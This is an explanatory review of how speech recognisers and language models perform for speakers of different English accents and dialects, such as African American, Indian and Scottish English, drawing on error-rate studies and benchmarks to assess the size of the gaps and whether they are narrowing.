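# How speech and language technology performs across English accents and dialects, and whether the gaps are unfair

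## What are accents and dialects, and how do machines process English?

Speech and language technology is software that processes spoken or written language, such as dictation programs, automatic captions, voice assistants and chatbots. It works better for some English speakers than for others. A program that transcribes an American newsreader with almost no errors may garble the words of a caller from Chennai or Glasgow, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently depending on the user's grammar. Researchers have measured these gaps for about a decade and disagree about which are unfair.

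### Accents, dialects and varieties

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Every speaker has one, shaped by region, social group and first language. Many Black Americans, for instance, pronounce "ten" and "tin" alike, because the vowel of "ten" becomes the vowel of "tin" before sounds such as n and m, according to *African American English*, a chapter in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages. Second-language speakers, who learned English after another language, usually carry over some sounds from their first.

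A dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary, and usually its own pronunciation. In African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. Linguists call this the habitual "be". eWAVE's *Invariant be as habitual marker*, an entry in a database of the world's Englishes, lists 18 varieties with the feature and 50 without. Indian English has its own idioms. An office worker in Delhi may close an email with "please do the needful" (please do whatever is necessary) or "prepone" a meeting (move it earlier). Indian English also varies within India by region and first language.

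"Variety" is the neutral word for any form of a language, prestigious or not. Linguists find it useful partly because the distinction between a language and a dialect depends more on politics than on grammar. Swedish and Norwegian count as separate languages, though their speakers generally understand each other, while many people call the varieties of Chinese "dialects" even though their speakers cannot understand one another. The Linguistic Society of America gives both examples in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which it passed after a Californian school board decided to take its Black pupils' variety into account in teaching ("Ebonics" is another name for AAE).

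Accent and dialect can vary independently. A Glasgow lawyer, for example, may use entirely standard grammar in a strong Scottish accent. In *Standard English*, the linguist Peter Trudgill put the share of people in Britain who combine standard grammar with a regional accent at 9 to 12 per cent. The distinction matters for software because a chatbot that reads typed messages processes only grammar, vocabulary and spelling, while a program that transcribes speech must also handle accent.

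### Rules, and how one variety becomes the standard

African American English (AAE), like every natural variety, follows rules, so linguists reject the view of many English speakers that "Sue be singing" is a botched "Sue is singing". These rules are patterns that speakers follow without being taught, and the evidence for them is that speakers accept some sentences and reject others. The habitual "be" describes something that recurs. AAE speakers can say that baptismal pools "be behind the choir stands" when they mean churches in general, but they don't say it of one particular pool, because its location is permanent.

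Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes how Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the distinction in 1998 on children of about five and six. Jackson showed them pictures from *Sesame Street* in which Elmo was eating cookies and Cookie Monster lay sick in bed with none. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, and the children who spoke only the standard variety pointed to Elmo. The AAE speakers chose Elmo when she asked "Who is eating cookies?", so they understood "be" and "is" differently, while the other children did not.

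Pronunciation also follows rules. Many AAE speakers drop the final t of "accept", since p and t are both voiceless (the vocal cords do not vibrate for either), but keep the t in words ending in "nt", where n is voiced and t is not. They tend to pronounce the t in "acceptable", where a vowel follows it. APiCS Online also records differences within AAE, for example in southwest Louisiana and Appalachia, so no single speaker shows every feature. Not all Black Americans speak AAE.

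Since every variety has rules, something else must explain why one became the standard. In Trudgill's account, Standard English is the dialect of the group that had the most power, wealth and prestige, and dictionaries and grammar books then fixed its forms. William Caxton chose the East Midland dialect when he brought printing to England in the 1470s, and compulsory state schooling, from the 1870s, was meant to teach "Standard English" and discourage local dialects, as Garrett, Selleck and Coupland recount in *English in England and Wales*. Standard English can also be informal. Trudgill classes "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" as Standard English in a very informal style, and "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" as a formal sentence in a non-standard dialect, because of the verb "were".

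Countries have their own standard varieties of English. Yule's *Language and variation* lists Standard Indian English alongside the Canadian and Australian standards. Most tests of speech and language software use the American standard as their reference point. Linguists call it mainstream US English, though some papers use "Standard American English". Standard language ideology is the belief that such a variety is correct and the others are faulty. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that this ideology enters speech technology through recordings that favour prestigious varieties.

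### Three kinds of system

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. Its task ends with the transcript, and the field abbreviates it to ASR, for automatic speech recognition.

A language model works on text. Developers train it on a large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it, and that skill, with further training, lets it answer questions, summarise or grade. Forms that are common in the training text become easier for the model to predict than rarer ones. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, traced this effect with 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. American forms made up 76 per cent of the 28.9 million occurrences in 21 public datasets for refining models. They were also easier for all ten tested models to predict, even where both members of a pair took the same number of text units. British English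 has dictionaries, broadcasters and prestige, so its disadvantage here suggests that scarcity in the training data can be enough to bias a model. The problem is worse for dialects that people rarely write down.

A speech language model takes audio directly and can respond to it without first writing a transcript. Before such models, a voice assistant had to use a recogniser to transcribe speech for a language model, and many still do. Most of the speaker's accent is lost in the transcript, because the language model receives only the written word "ten" or "tin", which the recogniser may have chosen wrongly, and not how the speaker pronounced it. Dialect grammar can survive, since "be singing" and "is singing" are written differently. In a speech language model, both accent and grammar reach the part that produces the answer.

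### Inside a recogniser

Most current speech recognisers have an encoder, which represents the sound, and a decoder, which produces the words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes the encoder of Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper takes in up to 30 seconds of audio and measures the strength of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 snapshots. The encoder's first layers halve that number, and its later layers turn the result into 1,500 lists of numbers, each describing a short stretch of sound in the context of the surrounding audio. An accent that was rare in the training data can cause problems in the encoder, before the decoder produces any words.

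Decoders come in three main designs, which differ in how much they know about likely sequences of words.

The simplest kind of speech recogniser has no language model. The best-known method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which picks one letter, or a blank, for every slice of sound, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For "dinner", the raw output might be d, i, i, blank, n, n, blank, n, e, r, r, which becomes d-i-n-n-e-r. The blank between the n's keeps them from merging into one. CTC picks each letter without considering the others it has picked, so the method itself doesn't favour real words over near-misses. Engineers often add a separate language model afterwards to correct the spelling.

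Whisper's decoder learned a language model from transcripts. It writes the text one unit at a time, and each choice depends on the audio and on the text so far. If X is the audio and y₁ to yₙ are the units of the transcript, the probability of the whole transcript is a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Because each prediction depends on the preceding text, training on transcribed recordings (680,000 hours in Whisper's case) also teaches the decoder which words tend to follow which. Transducers, which are common in live dictation because they can transcribe while the speaker is still talking, likewise learn a small language model and use it alongside the audio.

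In the newest design, the decoder is a language model already trained on far more ordinary text than any collection of transcripts contains. Granite Speech, the test case in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026), has an encoder, a language model and a projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen have the same design. So do many speech language models, which often differ from these recognisers mainly in purpose. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares recognisers of this design with Gemma 4 and LFM3-Audio, general assistants that accept audio. After further training, the assistants' error rates were within the range of the purpose-built systems.

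A decoder's knowledge of language can help or hurt speakers of less common varieties. When the sound is unclear to the encoder, the decoder fills the gap with likely words, which are usually standard ones. Sometimes the result is a hallucination, text that nobody said. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Indian-accented recording. The speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the largest Whisper model tested wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Because the output is fluent, a reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt it. In another recording, the same model repeatedly wrote "the 1st day of the" in place of a sentence about a man named Boyd and his unpopularity with some officers.

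A recogniser's encoder may matter more than its decoder in how well it copes with an accent. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of recognisers that put either a CTC layer or a full decoder on the same kind of encoder, so the decoder is the main difference between them. When *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* tested one such pair across several languages, the share of wrong characters was 28.5 per cent with CTC and 27.8 per cent with the full decoder. The difference is small, but the test covered only one pair and was not about English accents.

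### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A person first writes down what the speaker said, and this reference transcript counts as correct. A scoring program then finds the smallest number of changes that separates the recogniser's output from the reference, and sorts them into three types:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), D is the number of deletions (missing words), I is the number of insertions (extra words), and N is the number of words in the reference.

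Suppose a speaker of AAE says "Sue be singing in the church choir", and the recogniser writes "Sue is singing the church choir now".

| Reference | Sue | be | singing | in | the | church | choir | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Sue | is | singing | – | the | church | choir | now |
| Error | | S | | D | | | | I |

There is one error of each type, and the reference has seven words, so the error rate is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. All three errors count equally, although dropping "in" barely changes the meaning, while replacing "be" with "is" turns a habitual action into a single event.

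The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent because inserted words count as errors, but the total is divided only by the number of words actually spoken. If a recogniser gets stuck in a loop and outputs twenty words for a four-word remark, it has made at least sixteen errors, a rate of at least 400 per cent. Real conversation can produce high rates without any looping. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a recorded phone call in which the output had six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 reference words, a rate of 76.9 per cent.

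### Misunderstanding and misjudging

Software can fail a speaker in two ways. It can misunderstand, getting the words or the meaning wrong. It can also interpret every word correctly and still judge the speaker worse, by giving a lower grade, a less favourable description or a poorer recommendation than it would for the same content in another variety of English. Word error rate measures only part of the first failure, since a language model can receive a perfect transcript of "Sue be singing" and still miss that it means Sue sings regularly.

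People make both mistakes too. The children who pointed to Elmo misunderstood a question in a dialect they did not speak. Teachers who mark a pupil down for speaking AAE may have understood every word. The Conference on College Composition and Communication, the American association of college writing teachers, holds that such negative attitudes are the obstacle to learning, not the variety itself.

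Outcomes often do not show which failure occurred. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which automated scores on spoken English tests varied with the test-taker's first language, and others in which commercial recognisers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately in job interviews that software then scored. A low interview score could come from a garbled transcript or from a scoring model that penalises the phrasing of an accurate one. Checking the transcript against the recording can reveal transcription errors. Detecting a biased scoring model requires a matched-guise test, which presents the same content in two accents or dialects so that any difference in judgment must come from the form. Some failures happen before transcription or scoring. Lin and colleagues describe speakers who lose their turn when they pause mid-sentence because the software treats the pause as the end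 of the turn, even though it would have recognised the rest of their words.

The two failures can also hide each other. A recogniser that writes "is singing" for "be singing" has made an error, but it has also removed a clue that a later language model might have used to draw conclusions about the speaker. A more accurate recogniser would keep the dialect wording, which would lower the speaker's word error rate but could raise the risk of misjudgment.

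## How much worse does speech recognition work for some English speakers, and is the gap closing?

Speech recognisers make far fewer errors than they did a decade ago, but on recent tests they still make up to about twice as many for some accents and dialects as for mainstream US English. Whether the gap is closing depends on the accent and on the measure. The absolute gap (the difference between two groups' error rates in percentage points) can shrink while the error ratio (one rate divided by the other) grows. For example, if a new recogniser cuts one group's error rate from 20 to 10 per cent and another's from 10 to 4 per cent, the absolute gap falls from 10 points to 6, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5.

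### The early tests

By 2016 Microsoft had a recogniser with an error rate of 6.3 per cent on Switchboard, a standard collection of American phone calls. In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) asked whether such gains had reached all speakers. Tatman checked YouTube's captions by hand on videos by eight men and eight women from each of five places (California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland). The videos came from the accent tag, an internet craze in which people say where they are from and read out words that regions pronounce differently, such as "caramel" and "lawyer".

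The captions had reliably more errors for the Scottish speakers than for the Americans or New Zealanders. Scotland's small population does not explain this, because New Zealand has fewer people and had the second-lowest error rate. Error rates were also higher for women than for men, especially in New Zealand and New England. To test whether pitch was responsible, Tatman recorded one American woman reading the list and shifted her voice up and down by as much as 60 hertz. Pitch made no significant difference, but the captions contained only nine errors in 434 words across all seven versions, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

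Single words are a hard test because the recogniser has no surrounding sentence to help it, and the accent tag's list consists of words that mark dialects. Tatman's results are therefore better evidence of which speakers had more trouble than of how much trouble they would have in conversation. The gaps also differed between products. Tatman and Kasten (2017) compared four American dialects in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* and found reliable differences by dialect and race in YouTube's captions, with the fewest errors for General American and for white speakers. The differences they found in Microsoft's Bing Speech were not statistically reliable.

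Three years later, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) made the problem widely known. It tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California.

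Since age and gender affect error rates, the researchers matched the two groups. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and estimated how likely each one was to come from a Black speaker, based on its length and the speaker's age and gender. They then paired snippets from the two groups with nearly equal estimates and dropped those without a close partner. This left 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in all, with similar ages, genders and lengths. The matching did not cover region or recording conditions, so the two sets of interviews may still have differed in other ways.

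Averaged over the five products, the word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, a ratio of 1.8. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, with error rates of 27 per cent for Black speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45 and 23 per cent. The average error rate was 41 per cent for Black men, 30 per cent for Black women, 21 per cent for white men and 17 per cent for white women. Men had higher error rates than women in both groups, the reverse of Tatman's result, so the two studies together do not support a general rule that recognisers favour men or women.

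The gap is wider for unusable transcripts than for average error rates. If a transcript with more than half as many errors as words counts as unusable, 23 per cent of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'. That is a ratio of about 14, while the ratio of average error rates in the same data was 1.8.

Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. All five products made more errors when the speaker was Black. Microsoft's error rates were 13 per cent for Black speakers and 7 per cent for white speakers, Google's were 17 and 11, and Apple's were 28 and 12. The averages across the five products were about 19 and 10 per cent. The ratio is about the same as in the full sample, but the absolute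 gap is smaller, at about 10 points. Because the words were identical, differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain this gap, and the researchers attributed it mainly to how the systems process sound.

Error rates varied with speakers' dialect as well as their race. The median was 20 per cent in Rochester, close to Sacramento (18) and Humboldt (15), but 31 per cent in Washington and 38 in Princeville. A linguist counted features of AAE, such as "it done changed" for "it has changed", in 150 snippets and divided each count by the number of words. The density was 0.047 features per word in Rochester, 0.088 in Washington and 0.19 in Princeville, the same order as the error rates. A single figure for "Black speakers" therefore depends heavily on how many of them speak AAE and how strongly.

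### How large the gaps are now

The most informative recent test for comparing accents is *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), from the speech technology company AppTek. It uses 129 hours of role-played customer-service calls by 156 speakers with 14 accents. The speakers spoke without a script, used similar equipment and came from the places whose accents they represented. Annotators transcribed the calls without help from speech recognition software. Because the recordings were new, no system could have been trained on them.

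The researchers tested 12 openly released speech recognisers. The table gives their average error rate, the rate for the most accurate one (Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B), and the average gap and ratio relative to General US speakers.

| Accent | Average WER (%) | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| General US | 7.1 | 5.0 | – | – |
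| Southern US | 8.8 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Irish | 9.4 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Canadian | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| African American | 10.1 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| British | 11.7 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| South African | 11.9 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Welsh | 12.1 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Mexican | 12.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Indian | 13.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
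| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 2.1 |

Each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, so a few unusual voices or bad connections can move a figure by several points. Most Canadian accents are close to General American, yet the error rate for the ten Canadian speakers was 2.8 points higher, which gives an idea of how large chance differences can be. The gap for the ten African American speakers was 3.0 points. All 12 recognisers made more errors for these speakers than for the General US speakers, but the recognisers were all tested on the same ten people, so this doesn't rule out an unlucky sample. The gaps of 7 points or more are harder to put down to chance.

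Commercial products also differ a good deal in how they handle accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a study for the company Hume AI, tested 40 recognisers on short clips from online videos, with human reviewers checking the transcripts and accent labels. Error rates were higher for second-language and other non-native speakers than for native speakers, by 2.15 percentage points with ElevenLabs Scribe and 8.04 points with AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Among the ten most accurate systems, error rates ran from 4.4 to 7.0 per cent for native speakers and from 6.6 to 13.0 per cent for a group that included Indian, Nigerian and Filipino speakers. The accent test used only 230 clips, ten per accent and about an hour of speech in all, so it can compare broad groups but not individual accents.

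Scottish English is a strong counterexample to Ayllon and colleagues' conclusion that the division between native and non-native speakers reveals more about fairness than regional differences do. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ten hours of YouTube speech in each of six accents: Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Filipino, Scottish and Singaporean. Scottish English had the highest error rate for 12 of the 15 systems they tested, including commercial products from Google and ElevenLabs. The lowest error rate for any system on the Scottish recordings was 24 per cent, and ElevenLabs Scribe, which had the smallest gap in Hume AI's comparison, had an error rate of 36 per cent. The test had no American recordings for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the accent and how much from difficult audio.

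The ranking of the other accents varies more from test to test. Indian English was the easiest of the six accents for 14 of the 15 systems in Tu and colleagues' test, with error rates as low as 7 per cent, but it was among the four hardest in the AppTek calls. Different speakers and recordings probably explain much of this difference. Scottish English was more consistent, ranking at or near the bottom in Tatman's word lists, the AppTek calls and the YouTube videos. These tests spanned nine years and used quite different material.

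Background noise can widen a gap that is small in quiet recordings. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), a study of speech models that take video as well as sound, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had error rates on clean audio of 7.2 per cent for Indian speakers, 6.7 for American speakers and 8.8 for British speakers. With other voices talking in the background, the rates rose to 43, 27 and 34 per cent. The noisy figures have margins of error of about 8 to 12 points, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which tested financial voice assistants on four British accent groups, reports an average error rate of 6.0 per cent for clean audio and 28.6 per cent when several kinds of interference occurred together.

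Low error rates on a popular benchmark do not reliably predict how well speech recognition will work for a particular speaker. The strongest recognisers in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) had error rates of 2 to 3 per cent on LibriSpeech, a standard test of people reading audiobooks, and about 38 per cent on the Nepali-accented recordings. The two tests differ in more than accent, so the 35-point difference is not due to accent alone.

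### Is the gap closing?

To see whether the gap has changed over time, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on the same eight datasets. The systems range from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual ASR, and include Google's Chirp 3 and several versions of Whisper. In each dataset, the researchers subtracted the error rate for a standard accent from that for the accent with the highest average error rate. The standard accent was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in one.

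Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. To look for a trend, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a system's release date and the size of its gap. The correlation is −1 if every new system has a smaller gap than the one before and 0 if there is no trend.

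The gap showed a statistically significant decline in two of the eight datasets, the British and Irish recordings (correlation −0.75) and a set of sentences read by second-language speakers (−0.60). In the British and Irish recordings, however, it widened again with each of the last few releases, and the newest system's gap of 9.2 points equalled the average for the whole period. Among the second-language readers, the system that did best for Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

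### Mean degradation

Metzger and colleagues also wanted to know how badly speakers can fare when a newer system does worse than an older one. Their measure, mean degradation, compares every system with every earlier one, keeps the pairs in which the later system has the higher error rate, and averages the increases:

mean degradation = average of (later WER − earlier WER), over pairs in which the later WER is higher

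Suppose three systems, in order of release, have error rates of 20, 30 and 25 per cent for an accent. The error rate rises by 10 points from the first system to the second and by 5 points from the first to the third. It falls from the second to the third, so mean degradation leaves out that pair and is (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 points.

In the set of read sentences, when a later system did worse than an earlier one, it did worse by an average of 11.4 points for Vietnamese-accented speakers and 3.9 points for mainstream US speakers. This measure, mean degradation, doesn't count how often systems get worse, so an accent with one large setback can score worse than one with dozens of small ones.

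| Dataset | Accent with the highest error rate | Its mean degradation (points) | Mean degradation of the standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Unscripted picture descriptions | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| One paragraph read by everyone | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish recordings | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
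| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The accent with the highest error rate had the larger mean degradation in all eight datasets. The difference was statistically significant in all but two, the British and Irish recordings and the shared paragraph, on which the first version of Whisper did unusually badly with American speakers.

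The largest setback was 65 points, between Whisper Large v2 (December 2022) and Meta's MMS (May 2023), for speakers whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. That was on the second list of short sentences. On the first list, the setback for Nkore speakers was 45 points. MMS was Meta's attempt to cover more than a thousand languages, and its output often contains strings that are not English words. When a Vietnamese-accented speaker read "without a doubt some of them have dinner engagements", Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, but MMS wrote "wit dou a doubt some of them hapdiner engagements".

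### How far the trend can be trusted

The 65-point figure shows how much worse speech recognition can get for people when they, or a company they deal with, switch systems. That risk is real, but it is different from one product getting worse over time. Whisper and MMS have different developers and aims, and MMS did not replace Whisper, so a Nkore speaker who used Whisper in 2022 could have kept using it.

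Comparing versions of one developer's recogniser avoids this problem, and the AppTek results include versions 2 and 3 of Nvidia's Parakeet. Between the two versions, the error rate fell from 6.2 to 5.5 per cent for General US speakers and from 9.0 to 8.1 per cent for African American speakers. It stayed at 12.4 per cent for Singaporean speakers and rose from 12.6 to 12.9 per cent for Chinese speakers. The absolute gap with General US speakers therefore narrowed slightly for African American speakers and widened for the other two groups.

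Whisper's results are more erratic. From Large v2 to Large v3, the error rate fell from 11.0 to 9.9 per cent for General US speakers and from 33.0 to 11.9 per cent for Indian speakers, but it rose for seven of the other accents, including South African (16.2 to 19.1) and Mexican (14.3 to 18.4). Some of this has little to do with accent, because Whisper is sensitive to how a long call is cut into pieces before transcription. Large v3 had a much clearer advantage over v2 when people rather than software did the cutting.

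Higher error rates may also account for some of the larger setbacks that Metzger and colleagues found. If a new system makes 50 per cent more errors for everyone, an error rate of 30 per cent rises by 15 points and one of 6 per cent by 3 points. Mean degradation would be five times as high for the first group, even though errors rose by the same proportion for both. The readings of *The Little Prince* fit this explanation. Mean degradation was only 1.4 times as high for Vietnamese-accented speakers as for mainstream US speakers, but the Vietnamese-accented speakers' error rate was 26 points higher on average. If the US speakers' rate averaged 5 per cent, the Vietnamese-accented speakers' rate averaged 31 per cent, about six times as high. Relative to their usual error rate, the Vietnamese-accented speakers probably had smaller setbacks.

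The gap of 9 to 26 points also describes the worst accent in each dataset, which the researchers picked for its high error rate. That is reasonable if the concern is the worst-served speakers, but the typical accent has a smaller gap. The samples are small. The eight datasets come from four collections of recordings, and four of the datasets use the same group of university students. The read sentences include only four speakers for each first language, and the American comparison for the unscripted descriptions is one recording by one of the researchers.

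The study also doesn't cover every kind of speaker. Seven of the datasets compare second-language speakers with Americans, seven consist of people reading aloud, and none contains AAE. With 16 systems, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 is not significant at the usual threshold, so the study could have missed a slow decline in the other six datasets. The results suggest that the gap for second-language speakers has not closed and that any narrowing has been slow or irregular.

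The comparison over time is even weaker for AAE. The gap was 16 points in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews and 3 points in the AppTek calls, and the ratio of error rates fell from 1.8 to 1.4. Some of this narrowing is probably real progress, since error rates fell for everybody. But the AppTek speakers were acting out customer-service calls, and nine of the ten African American speakers were women, who had a lower error rate than men in 2020.

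Tests on interviews with AAE speakers are less encouraging. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) used 10,036 utterances from an enlarged version of the collection that supplied the Black speakers in the 2020 study. Larger or better-trained models of the same family made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with two common AAE features did not consistently decrease.

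### Do bigger models widen the gap?

Roll and Graham's *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared ten recognisers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that the relative gap for second-language speakers grows as models get better, although many developers expect larger models and more training data to solve the problem. The second-language error rate was 244 per cent higher than the native rate for the smallest Whisper model and 504 per cent higher for Whisper Medium.

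These percentages combine different kinds of recordings, such as studio readings by native speakers and language exams taken by learners, so some of the gap comes from differences in task difficulty. The Speech Accent Archive gives the cleanest comparison because everyone reads the same 69-word paragraph.

| Whisper model | Native WER (%) | Second-language WER (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
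|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

With each step up in model size, the ratio of second-language speakers' error rate to native speakers' rises, as Roll and Graham say, but the absolute gap falls. A second-language speaker reading the paragraph aloud would find about eight errors in the smallest model's transcript and three in the largest model's. A native speaker would find two or three errors in the first and usually one or none in the second. The largest model therefore removes more errors for second-language speakers, but a larger share of the errors for native speakers.

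For someone who has to correct a transcript, the absolute gap is more useful than the ratio. The ratio becomes unstable as the native error rate approaches zero. If the largest model's native rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7 per cent, the ratio would jump from 4.7 to 6, though nothing had changed for second-language speakers. The ratio still shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall between the two groups. Errors are also uneven among second-language speakers. With Nvidia's Canary-1B, the average error rate was about 10 per cent for people whose first language uses pitch to distinguish words, as Mandarin and Vietnamese do, and about 5.5 per cent for people whose first language uses stress, as English does.

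The Whisper models in the table differ in size rather than age. Comparing them shows the effect of training a bigger model on similar data, but not whether the industry as a whole has improved.

### Few benchmarks test accents

Developers might not notice accent gaps partly because standard tests rarely measure them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 English evaluations in the technical reports on the systems they studied, and only 12 used a dataset with some deliberate variety of accents. Seven of the 24 benchmark families in those reports had such variety. Every report tested mainstream US English, but the reports on WavLM, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual ASR included no accent-diverse test. Whisper's developers were among the more thorough, with four accent-diverse datasets out of 14.

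Even with varied test data, a single published average can hide high error rates for some accents. Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, includes many English accents, but mainstream US English is by far the most common. Meta tested MMS on Common Voice as a whole, across many languages, so a large increase in errors for a small group of English speakers would barely change the average.

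Metzger and colleagues describe this pattern as an unofficial language policy. Developers use benchmarks partly to check that a new system hasn't become worse at something the old one did well, even when it was built for another purpose. MMS, for example, was meant to add languages, but its developers still reported where Whisper beat it on standard tests. The same check would have revealed the jump in errors for Nkore-accented speakers only if a standard test had included them.

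## Why do speech recognisers make more errors on some accents?

The usual explanation is that developers train recognisers on far more speech from some groups than from others. The encoder may then represent an unfamiliar vowel as a different one, and the decoder may expect a word that the speaker's grammar leaves out. Researchers have good evidence that both happen, but less evidence of how much each contributes to the extra errors.

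### Training data

The clearest counts of AAE in training data come from text. Deas and colleagues (2025), cited by Mojarad and Tang, found that AAE makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in open collections for training language models, or between one in 14,000 and one in 550. Developers filter these collections to discard poor text, and common filters remove AAE more often than mainstream US English. This affects speech recognition because the newest decoders are language models trained on such text.

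Recorded AAE is scarce too. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which supplied the Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 study, now holds about 160 hours of interviews. Adding all of it to Whisper's training recordings would have increased their total length by 0.02 per cent.

If a shortage of training data causes the errors, a little extra data from the right speakers should help, and it does. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used an automatic dialect classifier to select AAE recordings for further training. The AAE error rate fell by 7.7 per cent in relative terms, and the gap with mainstream US English fell by 38.9 per cent. These figures are consistent if the AAE error rate was originally only about a quarter higher than the mainstream rate, so that a small improvement closed much of the gap.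 *PAREDA* (2026) reports considerable gains for Whisper after further training on a small set of Australian, Indian and Chinese speakers. However, these speakers were discussing research papers, so some of the gain may have come from learning the technical vocabulary.

Training data can also differ from real speech in ways other than accent. Mojarad and Tang found that a recogniser trained on audiobooks transcribed the CORAAL interviews too poorly to use, so they switched to one that had also been trained on podcasts and YouTube. They also cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of dialects still performed better on some than on others, so equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal results.

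### Sound

Koenecke and colleagues found that recognisers made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers even when both said the same phrases, so pronunciation alone can produce a gap. Later studies have tried to identify the sounds responsible.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 native English speakers from Washington State, four each who were African American, white, Mexican American and Yakama, a Native American people of the region. Everyone read a list of words in the same short phrase. With the 2022 versions of the recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, the average word error rate was 15 per cent for the white speakers, 20 for the African American speakers, 21 for the Yakama speakers and 23 for the Mexican American speakers. The gaps varied by product, and IBM's error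 rate was 21 per cent for both white and African American speakers.

The researchers then checked the words that the recognisers got wrong for eleven features of pronunciation, such as "this" pronounced as "dis", "test" as "tess", and "pen" like "pin". For African American speakers, they drew attention to the merger of "pin" and "pen" and to a difference between "cot" and "caught", which many Americans pronounce alike. They concluded that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, remains a primary source of bias.

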